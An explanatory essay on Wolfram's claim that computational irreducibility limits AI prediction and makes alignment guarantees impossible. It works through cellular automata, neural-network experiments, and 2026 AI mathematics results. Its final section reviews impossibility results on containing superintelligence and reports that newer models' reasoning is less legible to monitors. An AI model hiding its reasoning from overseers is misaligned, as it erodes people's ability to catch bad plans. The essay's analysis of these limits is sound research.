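# Stephen Wolfram's argument that computational irreducibility limits AI prediction and alignment

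## What computational irreducibility means and how much of it is proved

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than it takes to run the process step by step. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica, developed the idea in the 1980s through experiments with cellular automata. These are rows or grids of cells that change in steps, each cell by the same fixed rule applied to its neighbourhood. He later made the idea central to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Since 2023 he has argued from it that no AI will be able to predict everything and that nobody can guarantee how a powerful AI will behave. Both conclusions depend partly on theorems but mostly on conjectures.

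### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

The simplest cellular automata start with one row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and add a new row below at each step. A rule sets each new cell's colour based on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram numbered them all.

In Rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of its left and right neighbours is black, an operation called XOR. Starting from a single black cell, the rows are 1, 101, 10001, 1010101. XOR is addition with 1 + 1 = 0, so the pattern is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives a formula for every cell. If the original cell is at position 0, the cell at step t and position n is white when n + t is odd. When n + t is even, the cell is black exactly when the binomial coefficient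 "t choose k" is odd, where k = (n + t)/2.

We can tell whether that enormous number is odd without calculating it. It is odd when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits, so finding the color of any cell in row 1,000,000 takes about 20 bit comparisons. Running the rule to that row would take about a trillion cell updates. For the cell 128 places in from the left edge, k is 64, whose single binary 1 lines up with a 1 in one million, so the cell is black. For the cell 64 places in, k is 32, whose single binary 1 lines up with a 0, so the cell is white.

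Rule 30 is almost as simple to state as Rule 90. A new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), and the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111. Because OR is not addition, Pascal's triangle no longer helps. The left side of the pattern settles into stripes, but the column under the original cell looks random. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) reports 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the column's first billion. Computing the nth cell of that column directly takes on the order of n² updates, and nobody knows a shortcut comparable to the one for Rule 90.

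### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Many of the successes of physics depend on shortcuts like the one for Rule 90. Wolfram's example is a single idealised planet, whose position on any date can be calculated from a formula without tracing the motion in between. He proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence to explain why this does not work for so many other systems. The principle is a hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. His main clue is universality. A universal system can carry out any computation, given the right starting condition, and systems as different as cellular automata, programming languages and Turing machines (idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape) can be universal.

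Wolfram derives irreducibility from the Principle. To predict a system in general, a predictor has to compute the outcome faster than the system does, which he argues requires more sophisticated computations than the system's own. If the Principle holds and the system is not obviously simple, no brain, computer or formula can perform them, so there is no general shortcut. Repetitive and nested patterns, such as the one Rule 90 makes, remain reducible, and practically everything else is irreducible.

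The doubtful step in Wolfram's argument is the inference that a predictor must be more sophisticated than a system to outrun it. Universality concerns what a system can compute, while prediction depends on how fast it can be computed. Two universal computers can run at different speeds, and a computer with a better algorithm finishes sooner without being able to compute anything more. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) derives a theorem close to what Wolfram needs from standard results. It shows that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of roughly the squared logarithm of the running time. Any larger gain would carry over to every program the machine runs, including programs for problems that provably need the time they take. But the theorem concerns the machine's performance over all inputs, so it does not rule out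 a shortcut from one particular starting condition, such as a single black cell.

Computer scientists received the Principle coolly. Scott Aaronson, in his *Book Review* (2002) of *A New Kind of Science*, thought it expressed "conventional wisdom" in his field. He complained that Wolfram restated existing ideas without precise definitions or proofs and claimed more importance for them. He also examined one of Wolfram's methods for finding irreducibility. Wolfram had presented a small Turing machine that takes exponential time to do its task, noted that no machine with four states or fewer does the task faster, and conjectured that no machine of any size does it substantially faster. Aaronson doubted that such searches could reach even five states, because the number of machines grows exponentially and analyzing each one can run into the halting problem. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle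 of Computational Equivalence*, went further and said the Principle had no content.

Aaronson discussed the review with Wolfram before publication, but the only rebuttal he describes came from Todd Rowland, one of Wolfram's employees, and it concerned the book's physics rather than Aaronson's criticisms of its computer science. Wolfram had grown more and more certain of the Principle, but he grants in the book that some aspect of it could turn out to be invalid.

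### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can still have features that a shortcut predicts, called pockets of reducibility. Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many of them. The idea is that irreducibility rules out a shortcut to everything about a system at once, but there are always more narrow questions to ask about it, and a shortcut will always answer some of them.

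In Rule 30, some of these pockets of reducibility can be identified. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge of the pattern repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. *Rule 30*, a page that the amateur research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler put online in October 2026, describes a consequence. At every second row, a white triangle begins just inside the right edge, and its width depends only on how many times the row number can be halved before it becomes odd. One million and 64 can each be halved six times, so the triangles at those rows have the same width. Because there are infinitely many diagonals, Wolfram's claim that there are infinitely many pockets is literally true for this rule.

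A process can have infinitely many pockets of reducibility and still have none where someone needs one. For example, the 54th diagonal from the right repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column at row t lies t diagonals deep, so this repetition doesn't help predict that column, which is the one that interests people. The general claim of "infinitely many" pockets also depends on what counts as one. Trivial facts, such as a limit on the width of each row, supply infinitely many, and no theorem guarantees that useful ones exist. One way to look for useful pockets is coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few aggregate quantities and ignoring its fine detail.

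### Chaos, undecidability and complexity classes

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with three older ideas. The most familiar is chaos, or sensitivity to starting conditions. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starts lead to very different outcomes, so a long-range forecast would require knowing the start with unlimited precision. Rule 30 is difficult to predict even though we know its start exactly, a single black cell. Rule 90, by contrast, is sensitive to its start but still predictable. Changing one cell in its first row creates a disturbance that spreads one cell further in each direction at every step, forever. Yet the patterns from separate black cells add up, so applying the binomial formula to each starting cell in turn still gives the answer.

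Undecidability is about questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine will ever stop, with no limit on the number of steps. The state of an irreducible system after n steps, by contrast, is always computable by running the system, but nobody can avoid that work. Undecidability and irreducibility both occur in universal systems. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, can imitate any Turing machine, so some questions about what it will eventually do are undecidable, while its state at any given step is computable but laborious to find.

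Complexity classes sort problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Irreducibility compares the computation needed to predict a process with the computation needed to run it. A process that takes little computation to run can therefore be irreducible, if no method gives the same result with less, and one that takes a great deal can be reducible if some formula replaces it.

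### Rule 110 and the Rule 30 prizes

The best-established results concern Rule 110. Under this rule, a new cell is black if the centre or right cell above it is black, except when all three cells above are black. Wolfram suspected by 1985 that the rule was universal, and his employee Matthew Cook proved it with a construction that appears in *A New Kind of Science*. Aaronson noticed that this proof didn't show Rule 110 could compute efficiently. It relied on an intermediate system whose known simulations of Turing machines were exponentially slow, so a quick computation might take exponentially longer in Rule 110.

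Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, and that predicting t steps of it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. Some of these problems, a class called NC, can be solved much faster by many processors working in parallel, in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of that length. If a P-complete problem such as predicting Rule 110 could be sped up in this way, every problem in P could be, which most computer scientists believe is false.

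This is good evidence for a limited kind of irreducibility. It depends on the unproved assumption that P and NC differ, and it doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as cutting t² steps to t^1.5. It also applies to the hardest starting rows, which may not be typical. Aaronson gave an example of how much this can matter. He considered Rule 110 in reverse, where the problem is to decide whether any permitted starting row leads to a given final row in exactly t steps, and proved that a polynomial-time algorithm solves all but a small fraction of cases.

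No comparable result exists for Rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists Rule 30's universality among the unsolved problems. Wolfram writes that he strongly suspects neither Rule 30 nor Rule 110 has a drastic parallel shortcut, but that there is "no way yet known to establish this for certain".

In October 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column. Does it stay non-periodic for ever? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps? All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The third question is the closest to irreducibility, but even a "yes" would only partly settle it, because the direct method takes about n² steps and a faster method could still take anywhere between n and n².

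Mathematicians have made limited progress on these problems. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. Whether the centre column could end up alternating between the two colours remains open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) addresses shortcuts more directly. The parity test for Rule 90 needs only a tiny device that reads binary digits one at a time. The paper shows that a device of that type would need at least 8,191 internal states to generate Rule 30's centre column if it read the step number from its last digit to its first. This rules out a very simple shortcut, but more elaborate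 ones remain possible.

Wolfram himself points out that a billion cells without visible order do not settle the question. He found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 200 steps, but after step 251 keeps the same value for at least a million more. People can also be wrong to assume that no shortcut exists. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones, which people had assumed until the 1990s was impossible. The effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

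### A formal definition

One problem is that the usual wording is too loose to prove anything about. If irreducibility means that the only way to reach step n is through all the earlier steps, a program that goes through slightly altered versions of those steps and corrects the last one would count as a counterexample, which nobody intends. Zwirn and Delahaye considered several other definitions before settling on one. For example, they rejected a test based on the length of the shortest program that prints each state, because an automaton that just adds a black cell at both ends in every step would count as irreducible.

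Their final definition starts from a machine that, given n, writes out every state of the system from the first to the nth. Let T(n) be the time the fastest such machine takes. Any other machine that finds the nth state for every n counts as an approximation of this simulation if, along the way, it writes down in order a piece of data for each earlier state. One fixed program must be able to recover each state from its data in far fewer than T(n)/n steps, the average number the fastest machine takes per state. A system is irreducible if every machine that predicts it is an approximation in this sense, and so has to follow nearly the same path as the system.

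From this they prove that no machine predicts an irreducible system faster than the best simulation, ignoring constant factors. Any predictor can be modified to run the recovery program each time it writes a piece of data. The modified machine writes out every state, so by definition it cannot take less time than T(n). The added steps take a negligible share of the total time, so the original predictor is about as slow and cannot take less time than T(n) either.

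The theorem is conditional, and Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of showing that any explicit system meets its condition. Their candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2^n written in decimal. The last does not meet the condition, because repeated squaring reaches 2^1024 in ten multiplications instead of about a thousand doublings. With fast multiplication, the total work grows only a little faster than n, while writing out every power along the way takes work that grows as n².

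## Why Wolfram says AI cannot predict everything

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram asked whether AI could eventually answer every open scientific question. His answer was "inevitably and firmly no". The argument has four steps.

1. Everything that happens in nature is a computation. A physical system works out its own behaviour step by step, much as a cellular automaton does.
2. Anyone who predicts the system has to compute as well, and so does an AI. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's.
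3. The predictor, whether a person or an AI, therefore cannot always jump ahead.
4. Nobody, with or without AI, will ever finish science. There will always be facts that take more computation to reach, and pockets of reducibility that nobody has noticed.

The most speculative part of Wolfram's argument is his claim that all of nature computes. He bases it on his Physics Project, which tries to derive the laws of physics from simple rules for rewriting networks. His conclusion does not depend on this claim, because computers are part of nature, and an AI that cannot foresee what every computer will do cannot predict everything. Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem about universal Turing machines already rules out a large general speed-up for idealised computers. Wolfram is right in this minimal sense. The remaining dispute is over how many of the things scientists want to know have no shortcut.

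Wolfram acknowledges that people might only ever ask questions that computational shortcuts can answer, since much of science and technology developed around such questions. He replies that we often have no choice about what to study, because nature determines it. That is an empirical claim about particular questions, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence cannot settle it.

### Why a superintelligence would face the same limit

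The argument applies however intelligent the predictor is. A larger AI has more memory and works faster, but if the Principle holds, its computations are no more sophisticated than those of a cellular automaton like Rule 30. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram considered minds with 100 trillion neurons, a thousand times as many as a human brain. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, he expects such minds to have more concepts and finer models of the world but still to run into irreducibility.

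However, irreducibility limits how many steps of a computation can be skipped, not how fast they can be run. A fast computer can therefore predict what a slower system will do by simulating it. Weather centres do this every day, simulating ten days of atmosphere within hours. Irreducibility prevents prediction only where the simulation would take too much computation, as it would for an atmosphere modelled molecule by molecule. A superintelligence with better hardware could therefore predict many things that people cannot, even if it never found a new shortcut.

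### Wolfram's experiments

Wolfram also makes a narrower claim about today's AI, by which he usually means a system, typically a neural network, that has learned from examples, often including a large body of human writing or records of real events. This definition excludes most scientific uses of computers, including his own searches through simple programs. He ran several small experiments to see whether a trained system could discover shortcuts on its own.

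Wolfram began by training a very simple neural network on part of a wave like the one a weight on a spring traces over time. The network learned to reproduce the part it had seen but failed to continue the curve. Further training hardly helped, and larger networks did better without solving the problem. When Wolfram changed the activation function, the formula each node applies to the sum of its inputs, the shape of the wrong predictions changed accordingly. He concluded that every network has a model of the data built into its construction. He grants that a network that had seen many trigonometric functions would surely continue the curve, but only because it had seen something similar before.

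For cellular automata, Wolfram used a much larger network, with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable parameters. He showed it 32 million examples of an automaton's evolution, each 64 cells wide, and trained it to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half. He then tested it on new patterns of the same width, each 64 steps long. Where the behaviour was simple, the network basically got it right. Where it was complicated, the network often produced something vaguely similar with the wrong details, and small errors grew as the pattern went on. More training helped until progress seemed to level off, but the error had fallen suddenly a few times during training, and Wolfram could not rule out more such drops.

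Wolfram also tested compression with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, so the narrow layer has to hold a summary. He trained a small one on 10 million images of a single automaton, with only two numbers in the narrow layer. The reconstructed images were "at best very approximate". In a related test, a network sorted images of many different automata by similarity and almost recovered the four classes of behaviour that Wolfram had identified in 1983. He takes this as a sign that networks can find some pockets of reducibility even when irreducibility blocks them elsewhere.

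Wolfram got a similar result with the three-body problem, which is to work out how three masses move under each other's gravity. He trained a network to predict their paths directly from their starting positions and velocities. It did decently on simple paths and worse on more tangled ones. For protein folding, he compared a neural network's predictions with measured structures. They agreed well for simple shapes but often much less well for complicated ones, even though all the proteins resembled ones in the training data.

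Wolfram calls the experiments a beginning and says he had not studied the research literature systematically. He says he would not be surprised if better engineering dramatically improved the results, "conceivably even changing my 'big-picture' conclusions".

### What a failed network shows

Wolfram counts the neural network's failure on the three-body problem as evidence that the problem is irreducible. This is weak evidence, because a shortcut can exist without a network finding it. In Rule 90, for example, each cell after 63 steps is black exactly when an odd number of 64 particular starting cells were black. This calculation is very short, but neural networks are notoriously poor at learning this kind of odd-or-even rule from examples. If a network failed on Rule 90, the cause would be the network or its training, since the shortcut exists.

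Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, found the same gap for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. They could set a small network's weights by hand so that it predicted the automaton perfectly, but networks of that size rarely learned the solution from examples. Networks needed many more parameters than the task required to learn it reliably.

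Another group had already done better than Wolfram on part of the three-body problem. Breen, Foley, Boekholt and colleagues (2020), in *Newton versus the machine*, trained a network on three equal masses that start at rest in a plane. Over a limited period, it gave accurate paths up to 100 million times faster than a leading conventional solver. The network does not solve the problem in general, because it covers only that period and a narrow family of starting conditions. Still, the result shows that a small experiment like Wolfram's can greatly underestimate what networks can do.

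Research on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, also supports Wolfram's argument. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers on many automaton rules at once. They inferred unfamiliar rules and predicted the next row with high accuracy, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to predict a row several steps ahead without writing out the rows in between. Networks with more layers did better. This would be expected if the layers compute the automaton's steps one by one instead of finding a shortcut, although a better-trained network might still find one.

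### Predicting only what matters

Scientists rarely need to predict every detail of a system. An engineer who wants the pressure of a gas does not need the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied whether coarse-graining can make an irreducible automaton predictable. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simpler rule that exactly described how the blocks changed. They found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including at least one universal automaton.

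Rule 146 shows how this works. Under this rule, a new cell is black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. From most starting rows, the pattern looks disordered. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three, look only at every third step, and call a block "full" if all its cells are black. Three adjacent black cells can only come from five in the row above, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were full before. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, and their entire future is easy to work out.

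Coarse-graining can also lose useful detail. In this example, the simple rule predicts only where solid black regions survive, and from a typical starting row they soon vanish. Coarse-graining therefore helps only if the quantities that stay predictable are ones that somebody wants. It also didn't work for every rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched blocks of up to four cells and found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but they found none for the other 16, including Rule 30.

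Many of the aspects of weather that people care about are reducible. In 2024 Wolfram expected neural networks to patch together typical weather patterns, and to succeed only if what people cared about happened to be reducible. Otherwise, he thought, the weather would have to be computed explicitly. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues, 2024) tested a network called GenCast against the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. It forecasts in 12-hour steps and produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025.

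These networks learned from decades of weather records that conventional simulations had helped reconstruct, so they did not fully replace explicit computation. Their accuracy declines with each day ahead, although chaos alone can explain that. But the atmosphere turned out to contain a large pocket of reducibility that meteorologists had not fully exploited with their equations.

Wolfram suggested that neural networks look successful at predicting protein structure partly because biologists judge a protein by its general shape. Yet *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) had already reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms in a blind contest, less than the width of a carbon atom. Wolfram's other suggestion holds up better. He thought the networks had probably found unknown pockets of reducibility, and he doubted that this would extend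 to proteins with random sequences, which are unlike anything in biology. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram shares his vision for humanity's AI future* quotes him predicting that AI would be "somewhat successful" at finding such pockets, with irreducibility "a monster at the gate". AI has done better than that with weather and natural proteins.

### AI systems that run code

Wolfram attributes the failures of neural networks to their shallow computation, which involves few successive steps. Data passes through a network's layers once to produce an answer, whereas an irreducible process may need millions of steps, each depending on the one before. He concluded in 2024 that AI's potential for discovery "pales in comparison" with that of explicit computation. Explicit computation led him to Rule 30 in 1981, for example, when he had a computer run every rule of a certain kind.

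This limit applies to a network working alone. A language model that writes out its reasoning passes through its layers again for every word, and an AI agent can write a program, run it for a billion steps and read the result. Wolfram's company connected ChatGPT to its software in March 2023. In a livestream transcribed as *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he compared language models to people, who also cannot run code in their heads but can use a machine that does. Agents now routinely write and run code, and one could repeat his 1981 search in seconds, so his contrast between AI and explicit computation has lost most of its practical importance.

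However, an agent that simulates Rule 30 does the same work as anyone else who simulates it, rather than jumping ahead to the result. Tools remove the limit that comes from shallow computation, but not the general limit of computational irreducibility.

### The forecast about mathematics

Wolfram's 2024 essay also predicts that AI will be of limited help in mathematical research. He pictures a proof as a path through a huge network of statements, where each statement leads to several others. He argues that there may be no shortcut through this network, so finding a path can require exploring all the branches. People choose exercises and competition problems to be hard but not too hard. Research problems aren't limited in this way, so he expects irreducibility at the frontier, "making it hard for AI to help too much". He expects AI to help mainly with code at the higher level where mathematicians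 think.

Wolfram had tried a miniature version, in which the task was to turn the letter A into the string BABA by replacing A with BBB or BB with A. A transformer that wrote out whole paths did perfectly for a while and then made illegal moves near the end. He got further with a network that only estimated the distance to the target, while an ordinary program made sure that every move was legal, and this combination reached BABA in slightly more steps than necessary. He concluded that AI could narrow a search but that nobody could count on it to succeed.

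By the end of 2026 the forecast had failed. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for eight decades. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called the result a "spectacular solution", and an OpenAI researcher said it came from a general model without human input, according to the Washington Post. In July mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable. That conjecture said that if a map built from polynomials has the same non-zero local scaling factor everywhere, another such map can undo it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

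The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits the AI model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified it the next day.

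None of this refutes irreducibility, which allows any number of particular shortcuts. In mathematics, the general limit can be proved. Suppose a formula could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this question is undecidable for ordinary arithmetic. So no such formula exists for an AI or anyone else to use, and for any limit we could calculate in advance, some short theorems have only longer proofs.

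The results do undermine Wolfram's assumption about where the famous open problems lie. In 2024 he asked whether the mathematics that people choose to study might stay entirely within pockets of reducibility, and he thought its difficulty showed that it does not. Many celebrated problems now appear to be hard for people but not irreducible. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao considered it "highly unlikely" that brute force would have found the Jacobian counterexample, which suggests that the search followed some structure. The successes do not show how common such structure is, because the problems that AI failed to solve get much less attention.

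Solving a problem about an unpredictable system is also different from predicting the system. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem among the year's breakthroughs. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The answer is a general fact about fluids, and knowing it does not let anyone predict where a particular eddy will go.

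Wolfram also expected in 2024 that computers would produce correct proofs that pass through unfamiliar territory and that nobody could turn into a story people understand, and this has held up well. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of code and came without an explanatory paper. De Toffoli and Duede deny that such a thing is a proof, because they think a proof must give people insight. The Riemann proof's length may not be a sign of irreducibility, though. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge betting that most of the proof is unnecessary.

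In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes announcement and before the Riemann proof, Wolfram responded to the wave of results in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* He calls AI "unquestionably useful" and values it most for searching the mathematical literature and combining results that no single person would have read together. This is considerably more than the help with code he had foreseen. But he thinks many commentators misunderstand what mathematics is. He recalls that people also predicted the end of mathematics when his company released Mathematica in 1988, and that the software instead raised the level of mathematics people could do. In his view, great mathematics depends above all on the choice of questions, which comes from human imagination.

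The year's results are compatible with this, since people had posed the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis long before any AI worked on them. But his claim has changed since 2024, when he expected AI to struggle to find proofs at the frontier. He now argues that finding proofs was never the core of mathematics.

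## Why Wolfram says alignment cannot be guaranteed

If nobody can work out the result of an irreducible process faster than by running it, nobody can foresee everything that an AI running such a process will do. Wolfram (2023) concluded from this in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that we can never guarantee that a powerful AI will do nothing bad. A guarantee here means proof that a system will never do a specified thing, not just strong evidence that it is unlikely to.

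### From irreducibility to the missing guarantee

Wolfram's argument starts from why AI is useful. People run programs because they cannot work out the answers themselves, and he holds that the more deeply they use computation, the more irreducibility they will meet. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), he asked what the point of running a program is if you can completely foresee what it will do. The argument also applies to very simple AIs, because they may work in an irreducible environment. For example, a controller that runs a power grid by a fixed rule still has to respond to the weather and to millions of people.

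Wolfram rejects four ways to guarantee alignment. Designers can write rules for the AI, but they cannot work out everything the rules will lead to. They can train it on examples, but they cannot know whether the trained system could make a particular mistake. They can test it, but only on cases that somebody thought to try, and he asks what an AI in charge would do in an earthquake unlike any before. They can try to prove that the AI will never do anything "crazy", but he thinks irreducibility blocks such a proof for any realistic definition of the word. He adds that nobody can prove this about human leaders either, and that people trust them more than AIs partly because leaders also suffer when things go wrong.

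According to Wolfram, the only systematic way to avoid the limits that irreducibility puts on alignment is to build an AI whose behaviour is reducible, which means it "can't make use of the full power of computation".

This conclusion goes further than Wolfram's premises. A guarantee concerns only one feature of a system, and Wolfram himself holds that every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility. His argument therefore works only if safety lies outside those pockets, which he asserts more than he argues for.

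### Deciding, expressing and working out

Irreducibility is one of several obstacles Wolfram describes. Before it matters, people have to decide what counts as bad, which he thinks no theory can settle for them. They also have to express their decision. If they use examples, the AI has to extrapolate from them in ways nobody can predict. If they use a precise computational language, such as the one his company develops, people can read the specification, but like laws and contracts, it may not cover every case. Somebody then has to work out what the specification implies, and irreducibility makes that difficult.

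Suppose a hospital tells an AI never to let a patient get worse. The staff have to decide whether this forbids surgery, which makes most patients worse for a few days. They also have to define "worse" using measurements the AI receives. Even then, they may not be able to predict which treatments the AI will choose for a patient with an unusual combination of diseases.

Better prediction would help only with the last of these problems, foreseeing what an AI will do. Even a perfectly predictable AI can carry out a badly chosen instruction. Complete agreement about what is bad also doesn't ensure that people can foresee an AI's behavior.

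### Too shallow to predict, too deep to be predictable

Wolfram's argument about science says that an AI's computation is too shallow to predict the world, while his argument about alignment says that it is too deep for people to predict. Both claims can be true of different systems, but in 2023 the second did not fit ChatGPT, the best-known AI. Wolfram wrote in the same essay that computation as shallow as a typical neural network's cannot show irreducibility. He suspected that ChatGPT could formally carry out any computation by writing out the successive states of a Turing machine as text and reading them back, but he thought it almost never did this in practice. By his own account, then, his argument applied to ChatGPT mainly because of the world it worked in.

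Even a shallow network can be hard to verify. Running it on one input is quick, but a guarantee has to cover every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even for a common type of small network, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given output is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Wolfram didn't need to mention depth to argue that guarantees are hard to get.

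Reasoning models and agents that run code are no longer limited to shallow computation, so Wolfram's argument fits the AI of 2026 better than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023. But running an irreducible program makes an agent's conduct hard to predict only where its choices depend on the results. If an agent simulates Rule 30 to fill in a table, nobody can predict the digits, but what it does with the table may be routine.

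Written reasoning also gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before the AI acts on it, but that chance may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

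### Impossibility results from computability theory

Other researchers have reached conclusions like Wolfram's from established theorems rather than the Principle of Computational Equivalence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that strictly containing a superintelligence would require simulating it, which is infeasible in theory and in practice.

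The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that simulates the machine and then, if the machine stops, does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when the machine stops, so the checker could solve the halting problem. That problem is undecidable, so no such checker can exist.

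The same reasoning applies to many properties besides harm. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to AI. It represents the intended goal as a function that evaluates the AI's behaviour, and shows that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI whether its behaviour will always satisfy that function.

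However, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and a developer needs to check only one program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* accepts this and recommends building AI systems with guarantees from the ground up instead of aligning an arbitrary system afterwards.

Even for a single chosen program, however, a proof of safety may be impossible. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and do something harmful if it finds one. Mathematicians believe that the axioms are consistent, which would make the program harmless. But if they are right, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no one can prove this from those axioms. Developers can choose not to write such a program, but training might produce one whose safety is equally hard to prove.

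Real computers, unlike Turing machines, also have limited memory. An AI with a fixed limit on its memory and running time always stops, so in principle someone could check it by trying every input, but this would take too much work, as with the 10^5000 prompts. Irreducibility is closer to this practical problem than undecidability is, because it concerns the amount of work.

### A pump that nobody can predict

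Suppose a program uses Rule 30 to set a pump. Every minute, it reads the next seven cells of the centre column as a binary number between 0 and 127, then replaces any number above 100 with 100. The first seven cells are 1101110, or 110, so the pump runs at 100. The next seven are 0110001, or 49, so it runs at 49. Nobody knows a shortcut to the setting a billion minutes from now, but anyone can prove that it will not exceed 100, because the program's last instruction caps every setting.

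The proof would also work if the numbers came from Rule 110, which is universal. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil (2025) make the stronger claim that universal systems make full alignment between AI and humans mathematically impossible, and they propose a mix of competing AIs instead. Full alignment may well be impossible, but the pump example shows that a particular property can still be guaranteed in a universal system.

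Wolfram gives a more surprising example in his essay on bugs. He looked for cellular automata that turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. One of them first produces a disordered pattern, and the time the pattern takes to settle varies seemingly at random. But the boundary around the pattern never moves outward, and the rule inside keeps forcing the boundary inward until the pattern settles, so the automaton doubles every block correctly. He ran another automaton that looks similar on blocks of up to 100,000 cells and found no errors, but he has no proof that it will never make one.

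Wolfram accepts that a complicated program can be provably free of a certain kind of bug, but he maintains that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything computationally significant. This is doubtful unless "complete" means that the proof predicts everything the program does. We can prove that a sorting program always returns the names it was given in alphabetical order, yet we still have to run it to find out who comes first. This also answers his question about why anyone would run a program they can foresee, since they foresee only a property of the result and still need the result itself. Such proofs also exist for serious software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, which has had a computer-checked proof since 2009 that its code does what its specification requires.

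The dispute is therefore over whether the safety properties that matter are like the pump's limit. That limit, "never exceeds 100", concerns only the program's own output, whereas "never harms the patient" also depends on the patient's body. Nobody has a formula for "never deceives the user".

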